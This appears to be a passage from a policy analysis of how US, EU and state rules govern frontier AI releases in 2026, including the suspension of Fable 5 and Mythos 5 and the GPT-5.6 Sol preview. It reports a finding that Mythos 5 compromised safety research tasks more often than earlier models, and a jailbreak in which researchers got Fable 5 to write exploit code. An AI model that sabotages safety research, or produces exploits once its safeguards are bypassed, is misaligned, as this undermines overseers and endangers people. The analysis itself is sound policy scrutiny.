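METR has also evaluated models, but its most unusual access was to a developer's records during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. An investigator with that access can find out what staff knew and when, which no test of a finished model would reveal. But METR works at OpenAI by agreement and can't order the company to delay anything.

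### What a reader can verify in a system card

Most people can only read the developer's report. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research laboratory Simula examined how much a careful reader could confirm. Its researchers compared that system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

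Outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or private scoring methods. Others need a very large computing budget or a version of the model that the public can't use. Even when a benchmark is public, outsiders may not be able to check the score. Anyone can get the ExploitBench tasks, for example, but running them on the public version of Astra would mostly measure that version's safeguards.

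Simula found similar limits in the other companies' cards, but judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compare with others. It also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Someone who read only the latest card would probably miss such an omission, so comparing successive cards is one of the more useful checks an outsider can make.

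The researchers also objected that Anthropic's card put a UK AISI finding under a headline they considered reassuring. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Judging how serious this is requires the older models' rate, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold.

Anthropic had added a background measure that lowered performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, these tasks concerned how to build powerful AI models. Outside testers of the public product could mistake such a safeguard for a lack of ability. A visible refusal is much easier to interpret, since the tester knows that the model might have done better.

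A reader can check a developer's arithmetic, compare its conclusion with its stated threshold, and look for changes from one model card to the next. Only someone with more access can check whether the testers tried hard enough or left out an awkward result.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government began to organise that access on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

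The officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose them. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence for releasing AI models.

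Under the order, the 30 days of early access come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. News reports often simplify this timing. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, described the arrangement as 30 days of early access before publication. A full 30-day wait before the trusted-partner release could shorten defenders' head start. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, the wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. Developers could avoid most of the delay by giving the government access while they are still finishing the model.

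The testing provisions cover only cyber abilities. They don't mention nuclear weapons, so they create no public counterpart to the classified tests that the NNSA ran on Claude.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models under export controls, a different and compulsory power. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the directive had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

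The directive gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic initially had only verbal evidence that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government acted after learning of the researchers' report.

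In its defence, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 model, could produce the same demonstration. If so, suspending Fable 5 didn't deprive attackers of anything they couldn't get elsewhere. This is a good argument about the reported technique but weaker evidence about the safeguards as a whole, because a filter that lets through one harmless request may also let through a dangerous one. The detailed public account also comes mainly from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down.

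Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In his letter, reported by Fortune (2026), he credited Anthropic with working "to address risks associated with the Covered Models". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

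By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. It isn't clear how many of these promises were conditions for lifting the controls.

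According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the suspension. The department may have had other evidence, or may have judged that even strong safeguards weren't enough for this model, but outsiders can't tell which without a published standard.

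The US government, UK AISI and private testers had all tried to break the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this testing didn't prevent the dispute. The company and the government had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model should be withdrawn, so a clean test result settled very little. Read literally, the ban also applied to most of UK AISI's staff, who are foreign nationals under US law and were among the people best placed to judge whether the safeguards worked.

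Some critics suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes both that suspicion and the view that the government had created an arbitrary form of licensing after the fact. The government also made OpenAI change its plans later that month, which is some evidence against a purely personal motive.

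### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch.

OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It gave Sol and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and told the government who the partners were. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some components of an attack, but hadn't produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI had therefore placed it below the Critical level, and the company's own framework didn't require such a narrow release.

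OpenAI said that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. But OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release, including the limits of its benchmarks and the size of the improvement over earlier models. The government's request may have made the first group of users much smaller than OpenAI wanted, but it may not have been the only reason for caution.

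CAISI then tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

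The official seems to have been legally right, since OpenAI could have refused. But two weeks earlier, another part of the government had forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models, and a company that knows this may not treat a request as optional. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

### The framework since August

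On 3 August, it became public that the White House had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. Officials met the leading AI companies the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

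The public knows the general scheme from the June order, but not which models the government has designated, what level of ability counts, or which organisations are trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions*, including whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments. If they can't, UK AISI could lose access to the American models that make up much of its work.

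The government argues that the scheme adds security without slowing the industry. In the order, the president credited deregulation with the growth of American AI, but acknowledged that the most advanced models raise new national security concerns. A voluntary arrangement needed no new law, so officials could have one ready in two months. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the evaluations as part of an effort to strengthen the country's cyber defences. The NSA also knows far more about state hacking than a private tester could, so it may recognise a dangerous ability that a company would overlook.

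The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, accepts the order's aims but objects to the NSA's double role. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it points out that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The NSA's conflict of interest resembles that of a developer judging its own models, although the NSA has no model to sell.

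The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner.

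The assessors would probably be good at finding technical errors. They would be less able to resist political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose them, already has contracts with them, and includes the NSA. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would do more to reduce favouritism, since a rejected hospital or software maintainer could at least see which requirement it had failed.

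Other critics think the scheme already amounts to a licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. The think tank raises the hypothetical danger of an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, but concedes that the measures against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. It would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the decision is made public and can be challenged in court.

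Anthropic wants something similar, and said even on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set by law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would have Congress define each agency's role and put CAISI in charge of evaluation. These proposals would give the government more formal power than the June order does, but also put more limits on its use. Currently, a developer can pass every voluntary test and still have its model suspended under an unexpected export control.

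### What European and state law requires

The European Union and two US states have their own rules. The table compares them with the federal order.

| Rule | Cyber and nuclear risks covered | Testing | Disclosure | Bar on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025 | Offensive cyber abilities and CBRN | Required, usually with outside evaluators too | Report to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
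| California's SB 53, 2025 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | The developer chooses its methods and describes them | Public framework, and a report with each new model | None beyond the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | None beyond the developer's own framework |
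| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Cyber only | Voluntary, with a classified benchmark | No public report required | None |

The European code comes closest to making release depend on evaluations. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, test their models against it, and hold back any model that exceeds it. But each developer writes its own criteria and is the first to apply them. The Act adds a stronger check by letting the European Commission fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

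The Commission also needs to hear about problems that arise after release. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for the underlying models. A model's developer can therefore dispute what it must report.

California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A promise in that framework not to release a dangerous model can therefore be legally binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Delaying a leading model would cost far more than that. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

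The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers nuclear weapons incidents if the model gave a person expert-level help, but cyberattacks only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar attack might therefore fall outside the cyber part of the definition if a criminal group used a model at every step but directed it closely. Most developers' own cyber thresholds are broader because they also count help to human attackers.

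The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and made the law similar to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What needs to stay secret

The government has good reasons to keep its test tasks secret. Published tasks soon end up in training data, and an attacker could learn something from a realistic task. The NSA may also build tasks from flaws or methods it wants to keep from other countries. These reasons apply even more strongly to nuclear-threat evaluations.

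The reasons for secrecy apply much less to the threshold. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta publish their cyber thresholds, and an attacker gains nothing from reading that a model counts as Critical if it can break into hardened systems. If the threshold were very exact, a developer might train a model to score just below it. But the large developers with the most to gain from this can already ask the government whether a particular model is covered, so secrecy mainly keeps the threshold from people who are not taking part.

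The reason for keeping the procedure secret is even less clear. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the June order classifies the benchmark but not the voluntary framework. An official told Axios that the government wasn't going to "broadcast" everything just because it was unclassified. That explains why officials may withhold the framework, but not what harm publishing it would do.

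Smaller companies bear some of the burden of the framework's secrecy. Before the August meeting, Semafor pointed out that a company outside the briefings might have to decide whether to join a scheme it hadn't read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The secrecy is also a safety problem, because a developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model and so needs to know the standard beforehand.

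The government could publish a short record of each review without revealing any test. The record could state how long the testers had the model, whether they tested it without safeguards, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported Altman's remark that OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The review justified the 13-day delay if those changes closed a dangerous gap, but probably not if they were trivial, and the public has no way to find out which they were.
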